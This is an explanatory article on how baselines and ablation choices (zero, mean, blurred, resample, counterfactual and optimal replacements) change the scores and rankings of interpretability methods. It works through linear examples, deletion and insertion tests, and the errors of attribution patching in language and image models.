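# How the choice of baseline or ablation affects comparisons of interpretability methods

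## What are baselines and ablations, and where do they enter a comparison?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained machine learning model arrives at its outputs. A neural network computes its output using millions or billions of learned numbers. People can learn almost nothing by reading these numbers one by one, so researchers look for the parts of the input or the model that matter. An *attribution method* scores each part of the input by its importance to a particular output. The parts are usually pixels for an image classifier, and tokens (words and word fragments) for a language model. Other researchers study components inside the model, such as attention heads, which move information from one token to another. They look for *circuits*, subsets of components and connections that are thought to carry out a task.

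Papers regularly rank interpretability methods against each other. Most of these methods, and most of the tests used to rank them, depend on removing part of the input or the network and seeing how the output changes. But a trained network cannot run with a part missing. A classifier for images of 224 by 224 pixels needs a value at every one of the 50,176 positions, and whatever comes after an attention head needs some vector from that head. Retraining without the part would avoid this problem, but it would produce a different network from the one being studied. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual solution, which is to simulate the part's absence by putting another value in its place.

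That other value is the *replacement value*. Researchers call it a *baseline* when it replaces an input feature, such as a pixel or token. *Ablation* means replacing the activation of a component inside the model (the numbers it outputs on a given input) to remove the component's contribution.

Setting a feature to a replacement value is never the same as removing it. Several attribution methods borrow their mathematics from cooperative game theory, where a player is either in a coalition or out of it. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, point out that a feature of a machine learning model has no "out" state. In their example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input, a value of zero represents a patient in mortal danger rather than a missing reading.

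### The replacement values in use

The table gives an example of each kind for a photograph of a bird, a sentence, and an attention head. An embedding, in the text column, is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a token.

| Replacement | Photograph | Text | Attention head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Pixels set to 0 | The word's embedding set to all zeros | Output set to all zeros |
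| Mean | Average colour over a dataset | Average embedding over a set of texts | Average output over a set of prompts |
| Blurred | Smoothed copy of the same photograph | No natural equivalent | No natural equivalent |
| Noise | Random pixel values | Random numbers added to the embedding | Random numbers added to the output |
| Resample | The same pixels from another photograph | The token at that position in another text | Output on another prompt |
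| Counterfactual | The same photograph with the bird edited out | The same sentence with a name changed | Output on the sentence with the name changed |
| Optimal | One trained set of pixel values for all photographs | One trained embedding for all texts | One trained vector for all prompts |

Replacing a part with **zero** removes everything the part carried, including whatever is the same for every input. Ancona and colleagues call zero the canonical choice, but also an arbitrary one. They scaled their images to run from −1 to 1, so their zero is mid-grey, whereas in other work it is black. In text, an all-zero embedding corresponds to no word. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use it anyway, arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so zero is the limit of unimportance. That argument doesn't apply to a table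 column that codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, where zero is just the first category. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) give this example in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*.

**Mean** ablation removes information that varies across the dataset and keeps information that is constant. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show why this matters in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, using the much-studied task of indirect object identification. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and should continue with "Mary". Every prompt in the dataset calls for a name. If a component carries the information that a name comes next, its mean activation carries it too, so mean ablation removes only the information about which name, while zero ablation removes both. A circuit may therefore pass under mean ablation without the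 components that signal a name comes next, but it would need them to pass under zero ablation.

A **blurred** copy of an image loses edges and fine texture but keeps colours and coarse shapes. Sturmfels and colleagues note that a blurred baseline favours fine detail over smooth regions, because blurring hardly changes pixels that resemble their neighbours. Blurring is harder to apply to tabular data, where the order of the columns means nothing, so Haug and colleagues had to average over 1,000 random orderings to try it.

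**Noise** can mean replacing the original values with random ones, which erases them, or adding random values to them, which leaves a degraded copy. How degraded the copy is depends on the strength of the added noise.

**Resample ablation** replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input, drawn from a chosen distribution. Like mean ablation, it preserves whatever all inputs in that distribution have in common. The replacement is a value the component really produces, unlike a mean, but the surrounding activations belong to a different input. **Counterfactual ablation** takes the replacement from an input constructed to pair with the original. In the name task, this is the same sentence template with three different names, so that no name occurs twice. The two inputs differ only in their names, so the ablation removes only the information about the names. Both procedures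 are forms of *activation patching*, running a model on one input while setting chosen activations to their values from another run. Miller and colleagues call both procedures "resample ablation", so the term's meaning can differ between papers.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation *total* if the replacement is statistically independent of the input, and *partial* otherwise. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total. Counterfactual ablation is partial because the partner sentence it uses depends on the original sentence. Adding noise or replacing an image with a blurred copy is also partial. In a partial ablation, the replacement can carry information about the input that the model then uses. Haug and colleagues instead divide baselines into static ones, which are the same for every input, and dynamic ones. The two divisions do not fully match,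 since uniform noise is dynamic but carries no information about the input.

Li and Janson also distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt a model's performance. It can delete information that later parts of the model needed, and it can insert false information, which they call *spoofing*. For example, a resampled activation may carry a name from the other prompt, giving the model evidence for a person who does not appear in the sentence. Or the inserted value may contradict the other activations and put the model *out of distribution*, in a state unlike anything in its training. The output may then reflect that unusual state rather than the loss of the part.

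Their own proposal, **optimal ablation**, aims to keep the spoofing as small as possible. It replaces the activation with a single constant $a^*$ for all inputs:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(X;\, A \leftarrow a),\; M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the ordinary output, $M(X; A \leftarrow a)$ is the output with component $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that measures how far apart the two are. In practice, the search for the best constant starts from the mean and uses gradient descent. No total ablation can do less damage on average than the best constant, because the expected damage from a random replacement that is independent of the input is a weighted average of the damage from individual constants.

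On the name task in GPT-2 small, an early language model, the loss from optimal ablation for the median component was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resample ablation. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing makes up most of what the older ablations measure. A small loss is expected, since the constant was trained for it, so how each ablation ranks the components by importance is more informative. The rank correlation with the order from counterfactual ablation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation. On this model and task, the choice of replacement considerably affected which components ranked as most important.

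Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) apply a related idea to images in *Back to the Baseline*. They optimise an image until the features in the classifier's second-to-last layer are all zero. Their objective differs from Li and Janson's, but they also fit the replacement to the model under study.

### The replacement value in three formulas

Write $f$ for the model's output, $x$ for the input, $x_i$ for one of its features and $b$ for the baseline. *Occlusion* is the most direct attribution method. It replaces one feature and takes the difference:

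$$\text{Occlusion}_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } b_i)$$

*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, moves the whole input in a straight line from the baseline to $x$ and averages the gradient along the way, the gradient being the rate at which the output changes with a feature:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha (x - b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

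The baseline appears twice, in the factor in front and as the start of the path. Because of that factor, any feature that equals its baseline scores exactly zero, as the black parts of a killer whale do with a black baseline. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness, so the baseline also determines the total that the method divides among the features.

*Attribution patching* does for activations what a full run of activation patching would do, only faster and less exactly. Let $a$ be a component's activation and $\tilde a$ its replacement. To first order, the change in the output is

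$$f(\tilde a) - f(a) \;\approx\; (\tilde a - a)\cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}$$

with the gradient taken at the original activation. One backward pass through the network yields that gradient for every component at once, which saves a separate run for each. The replacement value is $\tilde a$, and it may come from any row of the table.

A small function that Sundararajan and colleagues use to criticise plain gradients shows how the three formulas behave. The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. For an input of $x = 2$ and a baseline of 0, occlusion gives 1. Integrated gradients also gives 1, because the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, and its average of one half is multiplied by a distance of 2. The first-order estimate is 0 because the function is flat at $x = 2$, although replacing the input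 with the baseline changes the output by −1. With a baseline of 1.5, all three formulas give 0, so the feature counts as irrelevant even though only the baseline has changed.

Some methods use a baseline even though they have no parameter for it, so a paper can use one without reporting it. For example, *gradient times input* multiplies each feature by its gradient, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. Ancona and colleagues interpret this as an implicit zero baseline, because the factor $(x_i - b_i)$ reduces to $x_i$ when the baseline $b_i$ is zero.

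### How the tests work

Nobody has a list of the pixels that truly mattered to a classifier, so researchers test attribution scores by acting on them. The property they hope to measure is *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. Two common tests come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, where they accompany a new attribution method of that name. The *deletion test*, a form of what other authors call pixel flipping, goes like this:

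1. Rank the pixels of an image by their attribution scores and record the model's probability for the predicted class.
2. Set the highest-ranked pixels to zero, a fixed number at a time, and record the probability again.
3. Continue down the ranking until every pixel is zero.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

A small area is better because it means that the output collapsed early. The *insertion test* instead starts from a fully replaced image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better.

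Petsiuk and colleagues used different replacements in their deletion and insertion tests. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image, because restoring pixels onto a plain canvas creates sharp outlines, so an oval patch on grey may look to the classifier like a balloon. The deletion test sets pixels to a constant instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Both reasons are sensible, but they concern how classifiers react to particular replacements, and the general idea of deletion or insertion does not determine which replacement to use.

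Later papers set up the insertion and deletion tests differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) starts insertion from a black image, and prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the original image, while insertion starts far from it. *TimeREISE* (2022) works with time series and starts insertion from a signal of mean values. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) applies the tests to language models, changes 5% of the tokens per step over 20 steps, and records how often the predicted class flips instead of how far its probability falls. With that score, a *high* area is good for deletion and a low one is good for insertion, the reverse of the original convention. Two papers that both report "insertion" can therefore differ in where the test starts and in whether a higher score is better.

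Picard and colleagues give a notation that covers all of these. A function $\Pi(x, u)$ takes an input $x$ and a set of positions $u$ and returns $x$ with those positions replaced. The attribution method determines the order in which positions enter $u$, and whoever runs the test chooses $\Pi$. Picard and colleagues tried single values, noise, local averages and shuffles, and replacements that preserve part of an image's frequency spectrum, and found that the ranking of methods under deletion depends heavily on $\Pi$.

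Tests of circuits turn the logic around. If a circuit $C$ really carries out a task, the rest of the model should be dispensable for that task. So the researcher runs the model on a normal prompt, replaces every activation outside $C$, and compares the output with that of the intact model. Miller and colleagues write the ablated model as

$$F(x) = M\big(x \mid do(a = \tilde a)\big), \quad a \notin C$$

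where $do(a = \tilde a)$ means forcing the activation to the replacement value. A close match counts as evidence for the circuit. In this test the replacement is not confined to a few spots. It covers everything outside the circuit, and the circuit takes its inputs partly from those replaced activations. If they still contain useful information, as means and counterfactual values do, the circuit gets it for free.

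### The method, the test and the correct answer

A comparison of interpretability methods can contain a replacement value in three places, and the values need not agree.

A baseline can enter a comparison through the method itself. Integrated gradients produces different scores for the same image with a black baseline than with a blurred one, and a results table usually lists only one of these versions under the method's name. The baseline used to compute the scores is *the method's baseline*. The test used to grade the scores also uses a replacement, *the test's baseline*, which is $\Pi$ in the deletion test and $\tilde a$ in the circuit test.

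Replacement values can also affect the supposedly correct answer that some comparisons check methods against. Miller and colleagues give an example using Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into the weights of a tiny transformer (the architecture behind current language models), so that the algorithm is known in full. The program reports, at each position in a string, what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection runs from the input to an attention head, which uses only the position of each token from it. Positions are the same in every input, so resample ablation replaces the positional information with an identical copy. This changes nothing, so the connection is not counted as part of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection is counted. Even complete knowledge of the program does not determine which circuit is correct.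 An earlier comparison of circuit-finding algorithms nevertheless used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, although the algorithms being compared used resample ablation.

Some tests compare an explanation with a correct answer without replacing any part of the input. In the *pointing game*, which Petsiuk and colleagues also report, a method scores a hit when its highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. The drawback is that the game measures agreement with people. A classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it, and a method that highlights the road can lose points.

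Two variables are *confounded* when they change together, so that one cannot tell from the data which of them produced a difference. In a comparison of methods, the variable of interest is the method, meaning the rule that turns the model's responses into scores. If every method comes with its own replacement value, the method and the replacement value are confounded.

The original RISE results show how the same baseline can enter both a method and the test used to judge it. RISE multiplies an image by thousands of random masks that dim some pixels towards zero, and gives high scores to pixels whose presence goes with a high class probability. Grad-CAM, one of its competitors, uses gradients and internal activations and replaces no pixels. On a standard classifier, RISE had a deletion score of 0.1076 and Grad-CAM had 0.1232, where lower is better. RISE may have a better rule for finding important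 pixels, but it may also benefit from probing the network with zeroed pixels, as the deletion test does. RISE also won the insertion test, 0.7267 to 0.6766. Because that test starts from a blurred image, the result is evidence that the shared use of zeroed pixels isn't the whole explanation, but these figures don't show how much of the deletion margin it accounts for.

To separate the effect of a method's baseline from the effect of the test's replacement values, an experiment has to vary one and hold the other fixed. Haug and colleagues ran four attribution methods, including integrated gradients, with six baselines each on five tabular datasets. In every test, they replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and measured the drop in the model's F1 score. Apart from sampling noise, any difference between two baselines within one method must therefore come from the baselines themselves.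 The differences were large, and no baseline was best everywhere. Because random noise was the only replacement tested, the experiment doesn't show whether using zeros or means instead would have changed the ranking of the baselines.

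## How can a change of baseline reverse a ranking?

Haug and colleagues varied the methods' baselines and kept the test fixed. One can instead keep every method's attribution scores fixed and change only the test's baseline. The top-ranked method can still change, even in a linear model, where one can check every step by hand.

### A linear model

Let the model be $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + c$. Replacing feature $i$ with $b_i$ lowers the output by

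$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } b_i) = w_i(x_i - b_i)$$

The weight $w_i$ comes from the model and $x_i$ from the input, but whoever runs the test chooses the baseline $b_i$. A feature with a large weight and a large value causes no drop if its value equals the baseline.

In a linear model, deleting feature $i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, regardless of which features were deleted before it. Deleting a feature earlier lowers more of the deletion curve, so the area under the curve is smallest when features are deleted in descending order of this drop. The same order gives the largest insertion area, because restoring a feature raises the output by the same amount. Since the drop depends on the baseline value $b_i$, changing the baseline can change which order is best.

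For $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ and the input $x = (1, 5)$, the output is 8. The gradient gives the scores (3, 1) and ranks $x_1$ first, while gradient times input gives (3, 5) and ranks $x_2$ first. In this example, the features have means of 0 and 4 over the dataset. The table gives the output after zero, one and two features are replaced, and the area under the resulting curve, computed by the trapezoid rule with steps one unit wide.

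| Replacement | Gradient ($x_1$ first) | Gradient times input ($x_2$ first) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, (0, 0) | 8, 5, 0; area 9 | 8, 3, 0; area 7 |
| Mean, (0, 4) | 8, 5, 4; area 11 | 8, 7, 4; area 13 |

A lower area is better, so gradient times input ranks higher with zero replacement and the gradient ranks higher with mean replacement. $x_2$ is far from zero but close to its average, so zero replacement removes five units and mean replacement removes only one. If $b_1$ stays at 0, the two methods tie at $b_2 = 2$, and the gradient ranks higher for any larger $b_2$. Areas can't be compared across rows because the curves end at different outputs.

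Both rows are reasonable comparisons. If $x_2$ counted a customer's purchases, the zero row would compare this customer with someone who bought nothing, and the mean row with an average customer. But a paper that reports only one row will present one method as the best, even though the other row ranks a different method first.

### Which methods does each replacement favour?

Picard and colleagues state two propositions about linear models. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion all reach the lowest possible deletion area when the test replaces features with zero. Saliency (the plain gradient) and SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input) reach it when the test instead adds uniform noise to the features.

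Many methods can tie for first place because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere. Saliency and SmoothGrad both return $w_i$. Gradient times input returns $w_ix_i$, as do occlusion and integrated gradients with a zero baseline. RISE returns $w_ix_i/2$ plus the same constant for every feature. The deletion test uses only the order of the scores, so this scaling and constant don't affect the result. The six methods therefore produce only two orders, and the replacement value determines which one does better.

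The proof uses the rearrangement inequality, by which the sum of the products of two paired lists of numbers is smallest when one list rises as the other falls. The conclusion is correct for zero replacement, but the printed proof lacks a minus sign, so its coefficients as written would mean removing the smallest contributions first.

The sign matters more in the noise proposition. Picard and colleagues draw the noise from between 0 and 1, so it averages one half. Adding it to feature $i$ makes $x_i - b_i$ equal to minus the noise, so the average drop in output is $-w_i/2$, which is a rise when the weight is positive. Removing the largest weights first then produces the largest area, and so the worst score. In the example above, this noise gives the gradient an expected area of 18.5 and gradient times input 17.5, so the gradient scores worse. With noise from between −1 and 0, the areas are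 13.5 and 14.5, and the gradient scores better, as the proposition claims. The proposition therefore requires either noise with a negative average or a test in which a larger area is better. If the noise averages zero, the expected output of a linear model doesn't change, and every removal order gets the same expected area.

The broader claim that the two replacements favour different methods holds despite the error. When noise is added, the input values cancel out of the formula, so the best order depends only on the weights. When inputs are replaced with zero, the best order depends on both the weights and the values. Picard and colleagues also found that the two replacements favour different methods in their experiments on image classifiers.

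A more general version of this result is older. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined a score called infidelity, which applies to models of any shape:

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the explanation, and $I$ is the amount the test subtracts from each feature, so $I_i = x_i - b_i$ for each feature it replaces and 0 for the others. The product $I^{\top}\Phi$ is the drop expected from the explanation. The rest of the formula compares this with the actual drop, and a lower score is better.

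Yeh and colleagues proved that the best explanation depends on the choice of $I$, the change the test makes to the input. If the test moves one feature at a time by a tiny amount, the best explanation is the gradient. If it sets one feature at a time to zero, the best is occlusion. If it moves the whole input to a baseline, any method that satisfies completeness for that baseline is optimal, including integrated gradients. If it zeroes random subsets of features, with a particular weighting by subset size, the best explanation gives Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among players. Except for the gradient, these results apply to the explanation multiplied by the amount removed. Each of these methods is therefore optimal on some version of the same test.

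The reversal in the linear example disappears when the methods are scored by infidelity, which helps explain why it occurs. In a linear model the actual drop is always $w^{\top}I$, so the gradient has zero infidelity under every replacement. Yeh and colleagues call the gradient a local explanation because it gives a rate of change per unit, and gradient times input a global explanation because it gives a total contribution. They recommend comparing the two types separately. A deletion test that includes both methods therefore compares a rate with an amount. Multiplying the gradient by $x_i - b_i$, where $b_i$ comes from the test's own baseline, would give the best possible order for either row of the table.

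That repair works only because the model is linear. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats explanations as simple models fitted to a complicated one in some neighbourhood of the input, and proves a "no free lunch" theorem that no explanation method does well in every neighbourhood. The proof works by choosing an input on which a given explanation is badly wrong and building a neighbourhood around it. A single explanation can be right everywhere if the complicated model belongs to the same class as the simple ones, as a linear model does when the explanations are linear. This exception rarely applies to neural networks, because their outputs are nonlinear functions of their inputs.

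### Curvature

The function from the earlier comparison of three formulas can also be written as $f(a) = \min(a, 1)$. It is flat where a component's activation $a$ is 3, so attribution patching predicts no change for any replacement. That prediction is correct when the activation is replaced by 2, but wrong when it is replaced by 0, which lowers the output by 1.

A change of baseline can reverse the ranking of two components under exact patching while leaving it unchanged under attribution patching. Let the output be $\min(a, 1) + 0.1c$, with both activations at 3. Replacing either activation with 2 gives exact drops of 0 for $a$ and 0.1 for $c$, and attribution patching's gradient estimates are the same. Replacing either with 0 gives exact drops of 1 and 0.3, but the gradient estimates are 0 and 0.3. Attribution patching therefore still ranks $c$ above $a$, which is now the wrong order.

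Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero has the opposite problem. It gives $a$ a score of 1, or one third per unit of activation, which is correct when $a$ is replaced by 0. When $a$ is replaced by 2, the score implies a drop of one third, but there is no drop. Integrated gradients therefore does better for this component in a test that replaces activations with 0, while the plain gradient does better in a test that replaces them with 2.

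Curvature also means that the effects of replacing components separately may not sum to the effect of replacing them together. If the output is $\min(a + c, 1)$ and both activations are 1, replacing either one with 0 changes nothing, but replacing both with 0 lowers the output by 1. Replacing both with 0.5 has no effect. Under zero replacement, a ranking based on one component at a time would miss the pair's joint effect, even though each measurement was exact.

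For smooth functions, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give a formula for the error. Write $\delta = \tilde a - a$ for the difference between the replacement and the original activation, and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the output at $a$. Then

$$\underbrace{f(a + \delta) - f(a)}_{\text{exact patching}} - \underbrace{\delta \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}}_{\text{attribution patching}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta + r(\delta)$$

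where the remainder $r(\delta)$ grows at most with the cube of the distance. Doubling $\delta$ doubles the estimate but quadruples the leading error. The replacement value enters through both the length of $\delta$ and its direction, since a network may curve sharply one way and hardly at all another.

Zhang and Wang's correction computes the term with $H$ and adds it to the estimate, which takes about three times as much computation as plain attribution patching. The correction wouldn't help with $\min(a, 1)$, whose second derivative at 3 is also zero, because measurements at the starting point don't reflect a bend further along. Their multi-step version divides the path into equal parts and takes new measurements at each. On the move from 3 to 0, it estimates a drop of 0.6 with five steps and 0.9 with ten, compared with a true drop of 1.

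### Gradient estimates against exact patching

In real models, researchers can check attribution patching by running exact activation patching with the same replacement values. Any disagreement then comes from the gradient approximation, but the size of that disagreement may depend on which replacement values are used.

Zhang and Wang tested this directly for zero and resample ablation. The table shows the median relative error of attribution patching on three language models. In factual completion, the model predicts the next word of a factual sentence.

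| Model and task | Zero | Resample |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, name task | 13.2% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-410M, name task | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 19.2% | 17.0% |

On GPT-2, gradient estimates have almost three times as much error with zeros as with resampled values, but on Pythia the error is larger with resampled values. So neither replacement is safer in general, and one can't tell which is safer from the component alone. Zhang and Wang found that curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the component's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the replacement.

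Even when the median error is only a few per cent, errors for individual components can be large. One attention head in GPT-2 small, which detects repeated names, has the seventh-largest effect on the name task according to exact patching with swapped names. Attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. The second-order correction moves it up to 12th. The top of the ranking is otherwise fairly stable. Attribution patching finds 95% of the top 20 heads under exact patching, and the corrected version finds all of them.

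The correction can reduce or increase the error. With swapped names, it reduced the error on the five most important heads in GPT-2 from 18.1% to 12.0%, but in Pythia-410M it increased the error from 22.3% to 47.5%. Zhang and Wang attribute the increase to the Pythia replacements lying too far from the original activations for a single second-order step. Using five steps reduced the error to 18.0%. On the same Pythia task, the single-step correction reduced the median error over all heads by 50% with zero ablation and 36% with resample ablation. The change of measure, from the five most important heads to the median over all heads, may account for some of this apparent reversal.

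Mean ablation agreed much less well with attribution patching in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026). McCann trained five copies of a two-layer transformer to process nested brackets, replaced each component's activation with its mean, and compared the change in loss with the attribution-patching estimate. The correlations were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59, so in three of the five copies, components with larger estimated effects tended to have smaller measured effects. On Pythia-70m, a small public language model, the correlation was 0.05.

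Integrated gradients scores computed from a mean baseline had a correlation of over 0.9995 with the measured effects on the bracket models and 0.98 on Pythia-70m. These correlations are much weaker evidence for integrated gradients than they appear, because when only one component moves along the path, completeness guarantees that its score equals the effect of replacing it with the starting value. McCann acknowledges that the match therefore checks the numerical integration. The guarantee would not apply if the path began at zero and the test still replaced components with means.

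McCann attributes the failure of attribution patching to small, noisy gradients late in training, when the model has converged. This can't be the whole explanation, since Zhang and Wang also used fully trained models and found much smaller errors for attention heads. The size of the replaced part may matter too. McCann's Pythia test replaced entire layers, and in Zhang and Wang's results for Pythia-410M, the median error was 4.1% for single attention heads and 45.4% for the residual stream, the running total that all layers read from and add to. McCann's test also covered only six layers, which is very few for a correlation.

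*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) shows the effect of changing the replacement while keeping the model fixed. The study used two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instruction in several ways, such as using a synonym, naming an absent object, reversing a direction ("left" to "right") or deleting the text. They then ran the model on the altered instruction and restored the original activations one layer at a time. The altered instruction determines how much each activation changes when it is restored.

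For the model GR00T N1.7, attribution patching and exact patching correlated at 0.946. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the correlation was 0.089, indistinguishable from zero. The two methods disagreed most clearly in $\pi_{0.5}$ about reversed directions, which had the largest positive effect of all the alterations according to attribution patching but a negative effect according to exact patching. In four layers, the attribution patching estimates were close to zero or slightly positive, while the exact effects ranged from about −0.05 to −0.35.

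Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation for $\pi_{0.5}$ from 0.097 to 0.251, so the disagreement about order depends partly on the alteration. The improvement is modest, and the higher correlation is still not statistically significant by the conventional standard (p = 0.067). The ordinary correlation, which also reflects the size of the effects, hardly changed. Wulff and Cangelosi conclude that the reliability of attribution patching varies by model, and in their results the choice of model makes a far larger difference than any one alteration.

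Averaging over more prompts won't necessarily remove these errors. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that the errors of many components on one prompt tend to have the same sign, and that a component's error tends to recur on other prompts for the same task. In the paper's GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. A ranking averaged over a whole dataset can therefore still misplace the same few components.

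The regularity also makes the errors easier to correct. Zhang and colleagues measure a small sample of components exactly, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for the rest. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the mean error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates exactly. For average effects over many factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts for the same task reduced the error by 75% to 79%. The error formula gives no reason to expect these corrections to carry over to a different replacement value. For $\min(a, 1)$ at 3, the right correction is −1 when the replacement is 0, but applying it when the replacement is 2 would add an error to an exact estimate.

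## What happens to rankings of image methods when the test's baseline changes?

Researchers can use algebra to work out which attribution methods a baseline favours in a linear model. They can't do this for deep image classifiers, so they have to repeat the test with different baselines and see whether the ranking changes. Picard and colleagues ran the test with 11 baselines on a ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

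### Deletion rankings

Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using over 2,000 images from ImageNet's validation set. They then changed the baseline and scored the methods again. Their baselines fall into four groups.

| Group | What replaces the deleted pixels |
|---|---|
| Noise | Uniform noise; Gaussian noise |
| Single value | Zero; the dataset's mean colour; its median colour; a random colour |
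| Local | The image's own mean colour; pixels shuffled within a small area; pixels shuffled across the image |
| Spectral | The image with its wave magnitudes scrambled; the image with its wave phases scrambled |

The spectral baselines treat an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength (magnitude) and a position (phase). Each baseline scrambles one of these properties and keeps the other.

The deletion ranking changed substantially from one baseline to another. It was just as unstable on a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. That experiment used nine baselines and 6,000 explanations. Picard and colleagues chart the rankings but give no rank correlations in the text, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with other experiments. The results also don't directly test their proposition about noise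 in linear models, which concerns noise added to the pixels, because the noise in these experiments replaces the pixels.

Some baselines disturb the classifier more than others. Picard and colleagues filled whole images with eight of their baselines and gave them to the ResNet50. An empty image should not favor any class, but the network confidently predicted particular classes for several of them. Replacing pixels can therefore add false evidence for a new class, which Li and Janson call spoofing. In a test that tracks probabilities, this evidence lowers the original class's score even if the replaced pixels never mattered. Among the usual baselines, those that removed the most information, measured by the drop in the network's raw class scores, also produced the images least like its training data.

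Changing the baseline can reverse the ranking of two methods. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, compared RISE with Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50, deleting one pixel at a time. On a photograph of a flamingo, Grad-CAM scored better when zeros replaced the deleted pixels, but RISE scored better when a blurred copy of the image replaced them. Petsiuk and colleagues chose these two baselines for their deletion and insertion tests.

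A reversal on one photograph is weak evidence about the methods in general, because rankings also vary between photographs. With the baseline fixed at zero, Grad-CAM ranked first on a photograph of a chimpanzee and RISE ranked first on one of a beacon. Picard and colleagues' rankings are more informative because they are based on averages over many images and still change with the baseline.

Brunke and colleagues also found that the strength of the blur matters. They used a blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, which brought the probability of the original class close to zero. Earlier papers had used 3 or 5 pixels, which can leave it well above zero. Two "blurred" baselines may therefore remove quite different amounts of information.

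### Where insertion scores come from

Picard and colleagues also ran the insertion test on the ResNet50, with all 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations. The ranking changed much less across baselines than it did under deletion. This is surprising, because their linear results imply that insertion should depend on the baseline just as deletion does.

They argue that the stability is misleading because insertion scores come mostly from images unlike anything the network saw in training. To measure this, they used the distance to the nearest training example:

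1. Record the network's internal features for the training images. These features are the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer.
2. At each step of a deletion or insertion test, record the same features for the partly replaced image.
3. Find the training image whose features are closest, and take the distance to it. A large distance means that the partly replaced image is out of distribution for this network.

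They then marked the steps that supply 80% of the area under each curve. For deletion, these were a few steps where the image was still close to the training data, but for insertion, they were mostly steps where it was far from that data. Picard and colleagues say that about 80% of the insertion score therefore comes from out-of-distribution images. This figure is less exact than it seems, because 80% is also the cut-off they chose for marking the steps, and they give no distance in the text beyond which an image counts as out of distribution.

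The contrast arises largely from how the two areas accumulate. Suppose an attribution method does well on insertion, so that the probability rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the first 20% of the pixels return, then stays at 1. The total area is 0.9, and 80% of it has accumulated when 82% of the pixels are back, so much of the score comes from images with large replaced regions. Now suppose the probability under deletion falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the first 20% of the pixels are removed. Then 80% of the area has accumulated when 11% of the pixels are gone and most of the photograph is still intact.

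A method that does better on insertion also gets a larger share of its score from heavily replaced images. In this example, 44% of the area under the method's insertion curve comes from images with less than half their pixels restored. For a weaker method, whose curve rises steadily from the first pixel to the last, the share is 25%.

Picard and colleagues use this to explain the stable ranking. Every insertion run starts from an image that is entirely baseline, so a method scores best if it needs the fewest steps to produce an image like those the network was trained on. Some methods may do this well whatever the baseline is, for example because they restore one compact, recognisable patch. They would then score best with every baseline, even if the network had relied on other pixels in the original photograph.

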